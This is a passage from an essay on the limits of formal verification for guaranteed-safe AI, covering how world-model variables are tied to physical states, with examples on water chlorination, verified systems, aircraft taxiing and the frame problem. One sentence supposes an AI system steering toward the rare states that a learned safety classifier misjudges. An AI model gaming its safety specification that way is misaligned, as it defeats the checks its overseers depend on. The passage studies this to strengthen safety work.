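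Smith's explanation separates the relation between a program and its model of the world from the relation between that model and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of the first, confusingly called model theory, but Smith thought nobody had a theory of the second. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Since people write both the program and the specification in the model's terms, the proof covers only the first relation. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

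A specification can miss what people want even in arithmetic, which depends on almost no facts about the world. In Smith's example, someone specifies a program that takes a number and returns two numbers whose product is the original. The program is proved to meet the specification, but when the user enters 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. Smith still thought it was useful to attempt a proof, because people have to spell out their model in detail and many simple mistakes come to light in the process.

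Another of his false alarms is closer to the problem with names. An operator had mistakenly loaded a training tape, which simulated a full-scale Soviet attack, onto a spare computer. When the main computer ran into trouble, the spare took over, and people briefly mistook the simulated attack for a real one. The moonrise alarm happened because the model was too simple, and including radar echoes from the moon might have prevented it. But a better model of missiles and radar would have made no difference to the training tape, because the variables that were supposed to describe objects in the sky contained data from the tape.

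Smith also asked whose intention decides what counts as correct. The public wants peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defense, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician whose program distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. Everyone in this chain may know what their own terms mean. Similarly, at the waterworks, the regulator could know what the limit is for, the engineer what C stands for, and the contractor what the sensor measures, without anyone having checked that these are the same thing. So premise 2 can hold for each person separately and still fail for the system they build together.

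Smith noted that the people who build a computer system usually have its model only as a set of shared ideas. Guaranteed-safe AI improves on this in one respect, because people write the world model down.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies to it

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) was more pessimistic. In *Program verification*, he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which he called causal models of those structures. People can prove things about an algorithm by deduction alone, but they can only learn from experience what a program does when it runs on a physical computer, because that is a matter of cause and effect. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing the performance of programs is "not even a theoretical possibility".

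Ten verification researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticizing the magazine that had published it. They said that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because he had cited nobody in the field who promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. They added that his argument would apply equally to most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had promised such a guarantee. He denied having called verification useless and said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee what a program will do.

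Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviewed several of the more helpful replies, which address how mathematics applies to physical things at all. Bevier and two colleagues argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and the mathematical function it computes is too small to matter, and that anyone who denies any connection between the two would have to reject physics as well. Dobson and Randell treated a proof as evidence that a program will run correctly, since it rules out certain kinds of error. Barwise thought that people can learn about the world from a theorem about a model to the extent that the model fits, as in any other applied mathematics. He considered computers an unusually good case because people built them and understand them well.

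Later writers have mostly agreed. Paulson (2025) says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument only works against people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) refutes the claim that verification is impossible with a simple counterexample. Any program, even one running on real hardware, meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. The counterexample is valid, but only because the specification rules nothing out, so it doesn't help anyone who wants a guarantee of safety.

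Fetzer was therefore too pessimistic about programs. But Barwise was far less confident about what he called computer system correctness, meaning that the machine carries out the intended task in the world. Proving this also requires a model of the machine's surroundings and its users, including what the users believe, want and can physically do. Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. The world models of guaranteed-safe AI largely describe such surroundings. The best reply to Fetzer is that engineers understand what they have built, which is fairly convincing for a pump or an electrical grid but much less so for a town's population.

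Barwise traced much of the quarrel to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. He thought the confusion was natural during a proof, because intuitions about the real thing suggest which theorems to try, but people have to undo it when the proof is finished. Using one word for both makes this harder, as an exchange in the debate soon showed. Barwise had quoted Hoare's claim that people can deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to say that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that restoring them didn't settle what Hoare had meant, because computer scientists use "environment" both for a program's physical surroundings and for an abstract mathematical object.

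Nancy Leveson, one of the ten letter writers, has since described the limits of verification in terms close to Smith's. In a column for the same magazine, quoted by egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She also wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

### Where verified software fails

If Smith was right, verified software should fail mostly where the proved part meets something outside it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three such systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. All three were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code, with machine-checked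 proofs.

The team read the code and documentation, wrote test cases, and used a fuzzer, a tool that generates abnormal conditions, to disturb the network and the file system. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from similar unverified software, occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols, but found none there. Mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the proofs did prevent a lot of errors.

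Some of the bugs resemble a variable with the wrong referent. Verdi's server treated the result of a single network read as a client's entire request. A read can return only part of a request, and the server could crash trying to interpret the fragment. Others are closer to false assumptions. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer value, and a lost update could also hide later ones.

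The two specification bugs were different. For example, IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated packet could violate this property, which users might take for granted. Two of the bugs in the verification tools were more alarming because they could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are not enough to estimate how often verified software fails. Fonseca and colleagues also excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, which partly explains why the bugs they found were concentrated at the interfaces. But they searched the verified protocols thoroughly, so the difference in bugs between the protocols and the interfaces is probably real. The interfaces were also small, typically a few hundred lines, and the team's testing toolkit could detect 13 of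 the 16 bugs automatically. A world model would be harder to test in this way, because every variable that refers to something in the world needs a connection to it, and many of these connections are not software.

The operating-system kernel seL4 is one of the best-known pieces of verified software, and its proof also depends on assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues count hardware as part of what any such proof relies on. The processor and memory must behave as the seL4 proof assumes, so an overheated chip could make the kernel fail even though the proof is correct. When Paulson asked his colleague Gerwin Klein about testing, Klein's list of what still needs it included code in the verified kernel that the proof leaves as an assumption, configurations that the proof does not cover, and the timing of verified code. People even test verified code to confirm that its interface is the one they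 intended, since a proof can only show that the code matches what they wrote down.

No comparable survey of verified systems seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent evidence concerns Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. In its 2026 post *finding bugs in raft implementations*, Antithesis discusses bugs in ordinary implementations of Raft, whose design has a formal specification. The company concludes that the code is only as reliable as the assumptions of its programmers, whether people or language models. Antithesis sells software testing, and none of this code had its own proof, so the post is weak evidence about systems like Verdi.

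### What definitions, units, tests and shared practice add

Defenders of authored models can reply that McDermott's examples were unusually bad. Engineers rarely rely on a variable's name alone. They also define the variable, specify its unit, test it, and use it the same way their colleagues do. This is a good reply, and each practice helps in a different way.

Units are the easiest to formalize. Suppose someone enters a travel time of 24 hours as 1,440 minutes but leaves the decay rate at 0.05 per hour. The exponent becomes 72 instead of 1.2, and the model predicts almost no chlorine. A program that tracks units can reject this automatically. Checking units also rules out reading G1 as the voltage of a capacitor. But it can't distinguish chlorine from a drug, or free chlorine from combined chlorine, because all of them can be measured in milligrams per litre. The program also compares only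 declared units, so it won't catch the error if a device reports minutes to a variable declared in hours.

A written definition can specify what a variable refers to more precisely than its name can. "Free chlorine, in milligrams per litre, in a sample from the customer's tap" excludes the drug, the combined chlorine and the sensor at the plant. If the definition also says how to take and test the sample, a chemist could recover the meaning of G1 even after someone deleted the word "chlorine" from the entire model. In Yudkowsky's terms, this name would grow back, whereas HAPPINESS would not. But the chemist has to understand the instructions and carry them out at the tap, and the verifier does neither.

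Tests can reveal mistakes that a definition leaves in place. If the engineers raise the dose and G1 rises long before the water could have reached the tap, they have reason to suspect that the sensor is at the plant. They have to run this test in the real waterworks. Smith pointed out that a simulation only tests a program against the model again, and that people accept most software because it has worked reliably where they use it. Testing also has limits, particularly for software. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A few good readings from a sensor are therefore weak evidence of how the code that processes them will handle an unusual one.

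Shared practice helps because other people notice mistakes. In a 1979 article that Barwise describes, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because their peers examine its proof. They thought proofs of programs were too numerous, long and boring ever to get such attention. Names depend on similar attention. Many chemists, regulators and test kit makers use the term "free chlorine", and some of them would probably object if a waterworks used it for something else. Only a model's authors and auditors check how the model uses a variable invented for it. "Harmed" is a familiar word, but people have no common procedure for deciding whether it applies, so its familiarity may hide disagreements about what the variable should include.

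Auditors could use McDermott's test to find out how much they depend on variable names. They would receive the model with each name replaced by a gensym such as G1, along with the definitions, units and test procedures, and try to work out what each variable refers to. If they could identify G1 only after being told it was called "chlorine", its documentation would need more work.

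## How variables are tied to physical states

An auditor may be able to tell from the documentation that the engineers intended G1 to represent free chlorine at the tap. Whether G1's value actually tracks that chlorine depends on equipment and software that the auditor may never see. Any of four steps can fail while the others work: a physical state produces a sensor reading, a state estimator turns the reading into a number, the model takes that number as the value of a variable, and the specification sets limits on the variable.

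### From the water to the specification

A probe measures a sample, so the sample has to represent the water people drink. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Drinking Water Instrumentation Data Integrity Checklists* (2022) suggests placing the sample tap at least 10 pipe diameters downstream of the point where chemicals enter, or more than 100 if the flow is smooth rather than turbulent. If the tap is closer, the probe may measure water that hasn't mixed yet. The probe can also react to the wrong substance or get dirty. *Continuous Chlorine Detection in Drinking Water* (2019), a review of the available methods, lists this fouling as a remaining obstacle to reliable, low-maintenance sensors.

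Many probes output an electric current, which the state estimator has to convert into milligrams per litre using a calibration. According to the data sheet for Emerson's *Rosemount 498CL pH-Independent Free Chlorine Sensor*, the probe is only as accurate as the chemical test used to calibrate it. *Method 334.0* (Wendelken, Losh and Fair, 2009), the EPA's procedure for online chlorine analysers, allows that test to be up to 15% off at each calibration point. An error of that size could make 0.19 mg/L, which is below the lower limit, read as 0.22 mg/L.

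The estimator also has to supply values for the taps without probes, which are nearly all of them. If it calculates these values with the decay equation, they already contain the model's assumptions, so comparing them with the model's predictions tests very little.

The proof then treats the estimate, Ĉ, as if it were C. A more careful proof would assume only that the two differ by at most some δ. If δ is 0.1 mg/L, the controller has to keep Ĉ between 0.3 and 3.9 mg/L to guarantee that C stays between 0.2 and 4. The verifier can check this arithmetic, but the value of δ has to come from somebody who has compared the estimates with the actual concentration in the water.

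The last link can fail even when C is accurate. Suppose the regulator meant the lower limit to apply at every tap, but the engineers applied it to the town's average. The average could be 0.6 mg/L while the water at the end of a long, little-used pipe has almost no chlorine.

### A probe that counts chloramine as chlorine

When the waterworks begins to add ammonia, some of the free chlorine turns into chloramines, mainly monochloramine. Emerson lists monochloramine and dichloramine as interferences for its free-chlorine probe, meaning they can distort its reading. Chloramines can also interfere with laboratory titrations. *Interferences by Monochloramine and Organic Chloramines in Free Available Chlorine Methods* (1990) reports that when one treated drinking water was titrated, combined chlorine interfered by up to 50% of the free-chlorine response. Standard Methods' *4500-Cl D*, a reference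 procedure for the same kind of titration, also warns that monochloramine can affect the free-chlorine result.

Let F be the free chlorine, M the monochloramine, and α the fraction of the monochloramine that the probe counts as free chlorine. The reading is then

R = F + αM.

In the extreme case α is 1. Suppose the ammonia has left only 0.05 mg/L of free chlorine and 2 mg/L of monochloramine (illustrative numbers, like the others for this town). The probe reads 2.05, the software stores this as C, and C is between 0.2 and 4. But the limit was meant for free chlorine, which is at a quarter of the minimum. Even with an α of 0.1, the probe reads 0.25, which passes.

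As with the misplaced sensor, the proof remains valid because C itself is within the limits. The controller may even make the problem worse, because if its target is 1 mg/L, it will respond to a reading of 2.05 by reducing the dose.

A second measurement can reveal the error if it doesn't share the fault. Wendelken and colleagues require operators to compare the online analyser regularly with samples taken by hand. A common test for these samples uses DPD, a chemical that turns magenta in the presence of chlorine. But high concentrations of monochloramine can cause false free-chlorine readings in colour tests too, and analysers that use DPD have the same weaknesses as the hand test. If the analyser and the hand test both use DPD, their agreement is weak evidence that the reading is correct.

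How much this matters depends on how carefully people work. According to *Chlorine, Free*, a test instruction for DPD, 3 mg/L of monochloramine adds less than 0.1 mg/L to the free-chlorine reading if the chemist takes it within a minute, but the reading then drifts upwards. A chemist at the waterworks in the example who read the test within a minute would therefore find little more than 0.1 mg/L and raise the alarm, but one who read it later might not. The probe may also be better than the test. Kuntze, another manufacturer, claims that its free-chlorine probe does not respond to chloramines at all, and advises customers whose probe and DPD test disagree to check the test first.

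Competent waterworks staff know how to avoid these problems. The EPA's checklist gives measuring free chlorine after ammonia is added as an example of a badly placed sample tap, and Wendelken and colleagues tell operators to choose between measuring free and total chlorine based on the treatment process. But this knowledge is in data sheets and chemists' training, and it becomes part of the proof only if somebody writes it into the model.

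### Sound abstraction

Suppose the engineers add F, M and R to the model as separate variables, with the equation R = F + αM, and restate the lower limit as a limit on F. The verifier can then derive that an acceptable R doesn't guarantee an acceptable F, so it won't certify a controller that relies on R alone. The Level 4 world models of Dalrymple and colleagues, which require a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics, are the most extreme form of this approach.

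The definition of a sound abstraction is in a footnote. Let X be a set of detailed states and f: X → ΔX the detailed dynamics, which give each state a probability distribution over the states that may follow. Let A be a smaller set of coarse states with its own dynamics g: A → ΔA. The relation a: X → PA links the two by giving, for each detailed state, the set of coarse states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

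f # a ⪯ a # g.

The sign # means "and then". The left side means taking a step in the detailed system and then describing the result in coarse terms. The right side means describing the starting point in coarse terms and then taking a step in the coarse model. The sign ⪯ means, roughly, that the right side allows everything that can happen on the left. So the coarse model must include every outcome that can occur, though it may also include some that never do.

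A simple example without probabilities shows what the condition rules out. Suppose the detailed state is the exact chlorine concentration, which falls by about 5% an hour, and the coarse states are "low" (under 0.2 mg/L), "acceptable" (0.2 to 4 mg/L) and "high" (over 4 mg/L). A coarse model in which acceptable water always stays acceptable is unsound, because water at 0.205 mg/L falls to 0.195 mg/L in an hour. The model becomes sound if it also allows acceptable water to become low, and allows high water to stay high or become acceptable, while low water stays low.

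The water itself doesn't appear in this condition. X is a set of mathematical states and f is a formula, so a proof of soundness relates one formal description to another. Engineers might prove that the decay equation is sound relative to a model of the chemical reactions, and that this model is sound relative to quantum mechanics, but they can only find out by measurement whether the last description fits the water in these pipes. The relation a doesn't connect the formal description to the water either, because it starts from states in X, and somebody still has to determine which of these states the pipes are in.

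A chain of such proofs would still be valuable, because it would move the empirical step to a level where the evidence is much better. Free chlorine is the sum of dissolved chlorine gas, hypochlorous acid and hypochlorite ion, and chemists all identify these substances in the same way. In practice, however, people would have to measure α rather than derive it from quantum mechanics, because it depends on the materials and condition of the particular probe.

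Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using sensors with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications and a guarantee that any failure or tampering will be revealed. This would protect the waterworks from a broken or hacked probe. But a probe could meet its specification, which lists monochloramine as an interference, and still give misleading readings if the waterworks adds ammonia.

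### Missing data about the starting point

Even a perfect model of dynamics only predicts what follows from a given state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in another footnote that a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. The researchers want people to infer such facts from data, allowing conservatively for uncertainty.

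In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) considers this problem a major one, writing that obtaining data on initial conditions can often be the most difficult and expensive part of building a formal model. His main example is a proof that a new virus is harmless, which he thinks would require simulating the virus in a complete human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Both the computing power and the measurements needed for a whole-body simulation are far off. Google scientists took several years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte disks.

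Dickson's complaint that the paper proposes no solution is slightly unfair. The footnote identifies where the facts should come from, but it gives no procedure for getting them.

A commenter under his essay objected that nobody had asked for simulations of entire bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues give narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Ammann similarly argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that complete initial conditions are critical only for a deterministic model, and that a sound overapproximation can do without them. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would compare each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, people would only have to model a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres and check whether the viral protein can help the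 virus enter the cell. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Her reply succeeds against the demand for complete data, because a catalogue of surface proteins is much smaller than a map of a body. But the bound is sound only if the catalogue is complete, since a virus might enter through a protein missing from it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biologists know nearly enough for such work, and says that something like 40% of human RNA is "just unknown". The test also covers only sequences that get through the cell membrane on their own, and Dickson mentions that a DNA sequence could do harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

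Dickson describes the proponents as hoping to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñé replies in a comment that the specification can include a probability of harm. He is right, and the waterworks example already allows one failure in a thousand. Allowing for some risk makes the guarantee more realistic, but it doesn't reduce the need for data, because somebody has to observe many real pipes before the model can include a believable distribution of travel times.

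Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine described by a proof is the machine in front of them. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, which would tie a certificate to a particular system and show that nobody has altered the system since. This is a good answer for chips and software, but it would not reveal that an authentic, unaltered chlorine probe is in the wrong pipe.

### Learned bindings

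Unlike free chlorine, "harmed" has no chemical definition. For concepts like this, Dalrymple and colleagues describe Level 4 specifications, in which neural networks supply "learned bindings" to physical states. Such a specification might require safe(x) to hold in every state x that the system reaches, where safe(x) means that a network h, trained on human-labelled examples, gives x a score of at least 0.5.

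This could bring back the decoding that authored models were supposed to make unnecessary. Suppose the waterworks trains h on old laboratory records, each with a chemist's verdict on whether the water was safe to drink. All the records date from before the ammonia, when M was practically zero. A network that requires F to be at least 0.2 and one that requires F + M to be at least 0.2 would both fit the records perfectly. But when F is 0.05 and M is 2, only the second would classify the water as safe. ARC's two reporters present the same ambiguity, since they agree on every training scene.

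How serious this problem is depends on what the network takes as input. If h takes the model's named variables, the engineers can make up a record with little F and a lot of M, enter it and look at the score. This lets them find out which rule the network follows without understanding its internal workings. With five variables and ten values of each, they could quickly try all 100,000 combinations. With fifty variables there are 10⁵⁰ combinations, too many to try, and a network for "harmed" would probably need many more than fifty. If h takes camera images or the internal state of another network, the engineers have no named quantities to vary, and their task is much closer to the one that ARC set.

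Goodhart's law also makes testing on typical states less reassuring than it looks. A network that is right about 99.9% of them gives little protection if the AI system tends to find policies that lead to the remaining 0.1%.

Some decoding is therefore still needed, though it is usually easier. People know which of the network's outputs is supposed to represent which concept, so they don't have to search for the concept as they would in a learned world model. They still have to find out what that output responds to, which the proof does not show. Dalrymple and colleagues would remove this problem in Level 5 specifications, which AI systems assemble from parts that people have audited, but somebody would then have to express "harmed" in terms that people can audit.

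Sometimes people can avoid defining the difficult concept. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers can formalize safety for a whole self-driving car even when they cannot formalize what it means to classify an object correctly. The specification can require that the car hits nothing, without stating which pixel patterns count as a pedestrian. The neural network that classifies objects is then part of the state estimator instead of the specification.

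### Steering by camera

The standard test case for this arrangement is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading angle, and a controller steers based on these estimates. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the line.

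A consistent error in the estimate has the same effect as the faulty chlorine probe. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which deals with a similar problem on a runway, gives the steering angle as φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the distance from the centre line and θ is the heading error. If a controller of this kind receives an estimate of p that is always 2 m too high and a correct estimate of θ, it steers until the estimated p reaches its target of zero, which leaves the aircraft 2 m to one side of the line and outside Boeing's limit.

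To rule this out, researchers need a mathematical description of what the network will output in each situation. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls modelling the camera and the network its main challenge. One solution is to divide the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a few discrete states. Researchers then use a set of labelled images to count how often the network picks each state for each actual state of the aircraft. These frequencies stand in for the camera and the network, and an automatic tool can use them to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far.

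The result depends on the images, so *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides Boeing's dataset into bright and dark images and builds a separate description for each. An invented example shows why this helps. If a network is wrong on 1% of bright images and 9% of dark ones, its average error rate over equal numbers of each is 5%. If errors were independent at that rate, the probability of three wrong estimates in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. But an aircraft spends a whole trip in either good or bad light, so the probability is actually about 1 in 2,700 on average and 1 in 1,400 in the dark. Splitting the data corrects this error only for differences between images that somebody has thought of.

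*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the worst case, in which TaxiNet's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, and works out what conditions they would have to meet for two safety properties from the industrial partner to hold. A perception contract is likewise a condition on the estimates, for example that the estimated position is never more than half a metre off while the aircraft is within two metres of the line. Researchers prove that the whole system is safe if the condition holds, and rely on testing to check whether the network meets it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from lane keeping, where the state has three dimensions, to flight systems with six and twelve. Its contracts give the conditions under which an aircraft can land safely and a drone can fly through a series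 of gates.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) allows for perception errors while the system is running. Its network classifies each taxiway image into one of 15 states. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, replaces the single answer with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and a shield then blocks actions that would be unsafe in any state in the set. If the chosen probability is 99% and errors are independent, there is only about a 74% chance that the sets for 30 images all contain the true state. The technique also assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, which here came from a simulator.

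The most recent of these studies, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), includes a learned model of the images in its world model. It covers aircraft taxiing and emergency braking, in which a controller brakes a car 20 times a second using an estimated distance and the true speed. In both cases, the researchers checked whether the perception network gives similar estimates for generated and held-out images. Their plots compare medians and the middle half of the estimates, but a car's safety depends mostly on the rare estimates far outside that range. They ran the verification only on braking. That analysis takes the speed as given, so the link between this variable and the car's actual speed remains an assumption.

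So the world model is again partly learned, although people still chose its state variables. Researchers don't have to decode the image generator to know what "distance" means, because they can compare the estimates with the actual distance. This requires a measurement that doesn't come from the network, such as one made with a tape measure. A network trained to recognise harm could only be compared with people's judgements of harm, which may be wrong in the same cases as the network trained on them.

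## What a model leaves out

Good sensors and careful calibration help only with quantities the model includes. Every model leaves things out, usually without harm. A model can predict the chlorine level at the tap without including the colour of the pipes. But a model can also omit a cause that changes one of its variables, or an outcome that people care about. AI researchers began to study omitted causes in the 1960s, when they tried to describe the effects of actions in logic.

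### The frame problem

The frame problem is the difficulty of describing what an action changes without listing everything it does not change. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified it in 1969. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in the phone book and dials it. McCarthy and Hayes could not prove that the call would succeed until they assumed that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

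The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. Someone paints a red object blue in the house, then moves it to the garden. The rules are that painting an object gives it the new colour and moving it gives it the new position. These rules don't imply that the object in the garden is blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The author has to exclude that possibility by adding a frame axiom, a statement that a particular action does not change a particular fact.

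A model with 100 actions and 1,000 changeable facts has 100,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes five facts, 500 pairs describe effects and the other 99,500 each need a frame axiom, which states that the action leaves the fact unchanged. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in their lecture slides *Actions*, count about two frame axioms per pair, because they use one to say that a true fact stays true and another to say that a false fact stays false.

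Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, proposed a much shorter description, which uses one successor-state axiom for each fact. To write the axiom for a fact F, the author collects all the conditions under which an action makes F true, called P, and all the conditions under which an action makes F false, called N. The axiom is then

F is true after the action if and only if P holds, or F was true before and N does not hold.

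Brachman and Levesque give an axiom for when an object is broken after an action. Either the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. The axiom doesn't have to mention painting, telephoning or any other action that neither breaks nor repairs anything.

A thousand successor-state axioms replace the 99,500 frame axioms. The author also needs 100 axioms stating when each action is possible, and some stating that actions with different names are different. The successor-state axioms stay short because each includes only the actions that affect its fact. With five effects per action, the 1,000 axioms contain 500 effects in total.

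This saving depends on the assumption that P and N are complete, so that if F changed, one of the listed causes must have occurred. Brachman and Levesque point out that this assumption is the frame axioms in another form. Andrew Haas had proposed axioms of this kind in 1987. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* gives the example that if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down. That is false if the object can slip or a person can take it away, but a verifier that uses the axiom will still prove that the robot holds the object as long as it hasn't put it down. Reiter's subtitle calls his method "a simple solution (sometimes)", and Brachman and Levesque list the absence of hidden outside events among the formalism's limitations.

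The completeness assumption also makes mistakes harder to notice. When a frame axiom is missing, the verifier cannot prove something obvious, such as that the object is still blue, so the author looks for the gap. If the author leaves a cause out of a successor-state axiom, the verifier instead proves that nothing changed, even though something may have.

Most world models for guaranteed-safe AI would not use Reiter's notation, but they make the same assumption. In a computer program, a variable keeps its value until an instruction changes it. In the equation C = D·exp(−kT), the chlorine at the tap depends only on the dose, the decay rate and the travel time. If a pipe cracks and dirty groundwater gets in, the chlorine will fall faster than the equation predicts, unless the engineers chose a range for k wide enough to cover the faster decay.

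The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved, which is fair, since people can now describe an action's effects without listing everything it leaves unchanged. But they still need a way to know which facts to include. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant to an action's consequences. Most solutions rely on the observation that an action leaves most things unchanged, and Fodor questioned this too, because it depends on which things people count. He invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so turning off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe.

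The same point applies to sensible variables, not just to ones like fridgeons that nobody would put in a model. In a model that covers only disinfection, adding ammonia to the water changes a handful of facts. If the model also described the inside wall of every lead pipe in town, the same action could change thousands.

### Exceptions and unlisted facts

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition that an action needs to have its usual effect. It differs from the frame problem, which concerns what else an action might change. McCarthy and Hayes noted that a telephone call fails if someone has torn the page out of the phone book, the caller is blind, the company printed the wrong number, or the telephone system is out of order. The list could go on indefinitely. At the waterworks, an order for 2 mg/L of chlorine produces 2 mg/L unless the pump has jammed, the tank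 is empty, a supplier has filled it with the wrong chemical, or some other condition fails.

People usually deal with exceptions by making assumptions that they drop when they learn more. They assume that moving an object leaves its colour alone, until they hear that somebody moved it into a pot of paint. Classical logic does not allow this, because adding a statement to a theory never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics with defaults, and Cyc, a very large hand-built knowledge base, uses defaults too. A default is a sensible basis for action when there is no time to check everything, but a weak basis for a guarantee, because the engineers would have to add that the conclusion holds unless there is an exception they don't know about.

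Under the closed-world assumption, any fact that is not stated in a description, or derivable from it, is false. This works well for a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but badly for a register of old pipes, where a missing entry for a lead pipe on Elm Street may only mean that nobody has dug there. Belle (2012), in a dissertation on reasoning about actions, notes that applications often make the assumption, partly to keep the computation manageable, and that this limits their scope. Reiter's axioms assume that the list of causes is complete, but they don't require the closed-world assumption, so they can leave open whether Elm Street has lead pipes.

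None of these assumptions covers the case where the model has no variable for lead. Nobody can write the statement "there is lead in the water" in the model's language, so the closed-world assumption does not make it false. General wording in the specification doesn't help either. If the specification requires every contaminant in the water to stay below its legal limit, "every contaminant" means every contaminant on the model's list, so the verifier can prove the requirement without anyone having considered lead.

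### Lead in Washington's tap water

In November 2000, Washington, D.C., made the same change as the town in the example. The Washington Aqueduct, which treats the city's water, began adding ammonia so that chloramine, instead of free chlorine, would protect the water on its way to the taps. Free chlorine reacts with natural organic matter to form trihalomethanes and other by-products, and federal limits on these were about to become stricter. Chloramine produces much smaller amounts of these by-products.

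Lead levels in the city's tap water then rose. Federal rules require a utility to act if more than 10% of the homes it samples have over 15 parts per billion of lead in their water, and Washington crossed that threshold in the sampling year that ended in June 2002. In January 2004, *The Washington Post* reported that about two thirds of some 6,000 homes tested the year before had exceeded 15 parts per billion.

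The lead came largely from old lead pipes that connected houses to the mains. Free chlorine is a strong oxidant, and over the years it had helped to form a crust of lead(IV) oxide inside them, which hardly dissolves. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, and without free chlorine the crust was no longer stable. The lead in it took up electrons,

PbO₂ + 4H⁺ + 2e⁻ → Pb²⁺ + 2H₂O,

and became lead(II), which forms more soluble compounds. In 2004 the Aqueduct began adding orthophosphate, which coats the pipes with a less soluble lead compound, and lead levels fell.

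Nobody used a formal proof to approve the change to chloramine, but a verifier that modeled only disinfection would have approved it. The calculation below is for water that spends 48 hours in the pipes. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the federal trihalomethane limit of 80 µg/L.

| | Free chlorine | Chloramine | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose (mg/L) | 2 | 2 | – |
| Decay rate (per hour) | 0.05 | 0.01 | – |
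| Disinfectant at the tap (mg/L) | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.2 to 4 |
| Trihalomethanes (µg/L) | 90 | 40 | at most 80 |
| Lead | no variable | no variable | none |

The verifier would reject the old treatment on both counts and certify the new one. The model's predictions could all be exactly right, and the engineers could have grounded each variable perfectly.

A Level 4 model, which comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physics, could have the same gap. Soundness requires the coarse model to allow everything that can happen to its own states, here the disinfectant and the by-products. The detailed chemistry includes lead, but the abstraction discards it. The coarse model is therefore sound no matter how much lead dissolves, as long as it allows for any effect the corroding pipes have on the disinfectant.

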